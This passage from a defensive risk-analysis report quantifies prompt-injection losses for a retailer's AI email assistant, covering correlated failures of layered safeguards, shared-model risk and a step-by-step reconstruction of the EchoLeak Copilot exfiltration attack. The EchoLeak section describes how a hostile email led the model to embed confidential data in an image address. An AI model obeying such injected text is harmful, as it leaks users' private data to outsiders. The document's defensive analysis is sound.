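| None | 2% | £160 | 98% | £8,000 |
| Better model | 0.2% | £16 | 33% | £8,000 |
| Added filter, if its failures are independent of the model's | 0.2% | £16 | 33% | £8,000 |
| Refund limit | 2% | £40 | 98% | £2,000 |
| Better model and refund limit | 0.2% | £4 | 33% | £2,000 |

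In an ordinary month, the better model or the filter saves more money than the limit. But if someone finds a wording that works every time, only the limit helps, because the payment code pays no more than £10 no matter what the mail makes the model do.

The limit also costs money to enforce. If 300 honest customers a month claim more than £10 and each check takes £2 of an employee's time, the retailer spends £600 a month to reduce an expected loss of £160. It might sensibly choose a higher limit that affects few honest claims, as insurance against a bad month. The better model also isn't worth buying for this threat alone if it costs more than an extra £144 a month.

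### Where expected loss misleads

Microsoft advises against ranking risks by impact multiplied by likelihood, because a small likelihood can make a severe harm look unimportant. It recommends using impact to set priorities and likelihood to choose the response.

Suppose a leak of the customer list would cost £200,000 and each hostile mail has a one in a million chance of causing one. With 200 hostile mails a month, the expected loss is 200 × 0.000001 × £200,000, or £40 a month, so the leak ranks below false refunds, even though a single leak might close the business. The retailer also couldn't establish such a low rate by testing, since it would need about three million runs without a leak. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be £4,000 a month.

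Expected loss is a good guide for small, frequent harms whose rate the retailer can measure. For the customer list, Microsoft's advice to set clear "never do" boundaries is better. The retailer can enforce such a boundary by giving the assistant no function that returns more than one customer's records.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

Security advice often recommends several layers of defence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure rates, as the table did for the filter: 10% × 2% = 0.2%. This is correct only if emails that get past the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model.

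Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if the failures are independent. With the retailer's figures, the square root is 0.042, so even a modest correlation adds more than the original 0.2%.

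| Correlation (ρ) | Mails that beat both layers | Expected monthly loss | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | £16 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.04% | £83 | 88% |
| 0.43 | 2% | £160 | 98% |

The last row is the worst case, in which the filter and the model miss the same attacks. Of 200 hostile mails, 20 get past the filter and 4 can fool the model. If all 4 are among those 20, the 180 mails that the filter blocks would have failed anyway, and the retailer still loses £160. A monthly report of 180 blocked attacks would therefore overstate the filter's benefit.

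In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that a safety check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Failure rates alone | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
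| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed patterns and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges failed together nearly five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Yang also added a pack of extra patterns, which cut the pattern layer's misses by 20% on the stricter count but caught nothing new in a system that already had three judges. The retailer therefore can't tell from a supplier's accuracy figure how much a filter would add to its existing defences.

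Nobody adapted the actions in Yang's test to beat the checks. Someone who knows the patterns can choose wording that doesn't match them. The patterns also missed 53% of a set of cases from outside their intended field. The retailer's refund limit is harder to evade than a text pattern because rewording an email doesn't change the size of a payment.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences, against seven safeguards around two older open models. The success rate they calculated from separate measurements was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Much of the correlation between the safeguards' failures arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so the safeguards may not share a hidden weakness. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, so a correlation measured under one attacker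 may not hold for another.

Dependence can also help the defender. In the email contest, the attacks that detectors missed were much less likely to trigger the tool than the attacks they caught. Disguising an email well enough to pass the detector apparently made it less effective against the model. The retailer can't assume that dependence will help or hurt, so it should attack the complete system and count how often both layers fail on the same email.

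### When many businesses rent one model

A common-mode failure hits many systems at once through something they share. Suppose 1,000 shops each receive 200 hostile emails a month. For any given model, there is a 1% chance each month that attackers find a wording that always works on it. If they do, each shop using that model loses £8,000.

If every shop had its own unrelated model, about 10 shops would be hit each month, and rarely more than 20, for an average total loss of £80,000. If all 1,000 rent the same model, they lose nothing from this cause in 99 months out of 100 and £8 million in the other. The average loss and each shop's risk are the same in both cases, but an insurer can spread 10 losses a month over 1,000 customers much more easily than it can pay 1,000 claims at once. Attackers also have more reason to search for a wording they can use against 1,000 targets.

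Renting from different providers reduces this risk only partly. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected their attacks against two models and later replayed them on others. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign, which is trained to resist injection. They also transferred to other jobs, succeeding 37% of the time on simple coding tasks. If a retailer builds its filter on the same model that the filter protects, one attack could likewise fool both.

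Real shops that share a model would not all fail together, because their instructions, tools and limits differ. They would also all receive the provider's fixes. Each shop can prepare for a bad month by setting limits in its own code.

### Checking the method against EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal that information by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation.

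*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. The email's instructions read like a request to a human colleague. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email and put it into the prompt with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and placed confidential data inside a web address in its answer. The employee's browser then requested that address automatically, as it would for any image, which sent the data to the attacker.

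| Step | What failed | Assumption that failed | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters the prompt | A classifier for injections didn't recognise it | Repeatable behaviour, since the check worked only on some wordings | Microsoft |
| The model obeys the email | Nothing enforced a separation between the email and the employee's request | Commands stay separate from data | Microsoft, by limiting what enters the prompt, or OpenAI, by training the model |
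| The answer contains an outside address | A link filter missed an alternative way of writing links | None (an ordinary bug) | Microsoft |
| The browser sends the data out | An approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request | None (an ordinary confused deputy) | Microsoft |

The assumption about ownership failed for Microsoft's customers at every step. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Aim Labs' researchers knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Microsoft was better placed than most integrators. The underlying model was OpenAI's, but Microsoft controlled everything around it and could break the attack chain without waiting for a new model.

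A conventional analysis would have put the trust boundary at Copilot's login, which outsiders couldn't pass. The second analysis treats the model's answer as text that an attacker may have written, so analysts would check what a browser does with it. That check would probably have exposed the automatic image request, but they would have found the approved service only if they had also checked what each approved address could do.

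EchoLeak also shows that multiplying the failure rates of separate defenses can underestimate the risk. If the classifier, the link filter and the browser's list of approved addresses each failed independently 10% of the time, an attack would get past all three once in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers found a way past each defense in turn and combined those methods in one email.

Microsoft hasn't published every detail of the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict its use of outside messages. They expect controls on outgoing requests to stop the automatic leak more reliably than labels on untrusted text, although they ran no tests. Microsoft (2025) described a similar policy two months after the fix, writing that its approach doesn't depend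 on blocking every injection and that it uses ordinary code to close known routes for stealing data.

Fixing one route in code closes that route, but a large product has many, and others remained open. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in 2026. It again combined an injected instruction, an automatic image request and an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, although the victim had to click a link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another Copilot leak, which Microsoft patched in August.

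Willison (2025) calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The retailer's assistant has all three, and an attacker wouldn't need a hidden image, because the assistant mails its answer to whoever wrote in. The retailer has to read and answer customers' mail, but it can make sure that the look-up returns only the sender's own orders and that ordinary code, not the model, sets the address on the reply.
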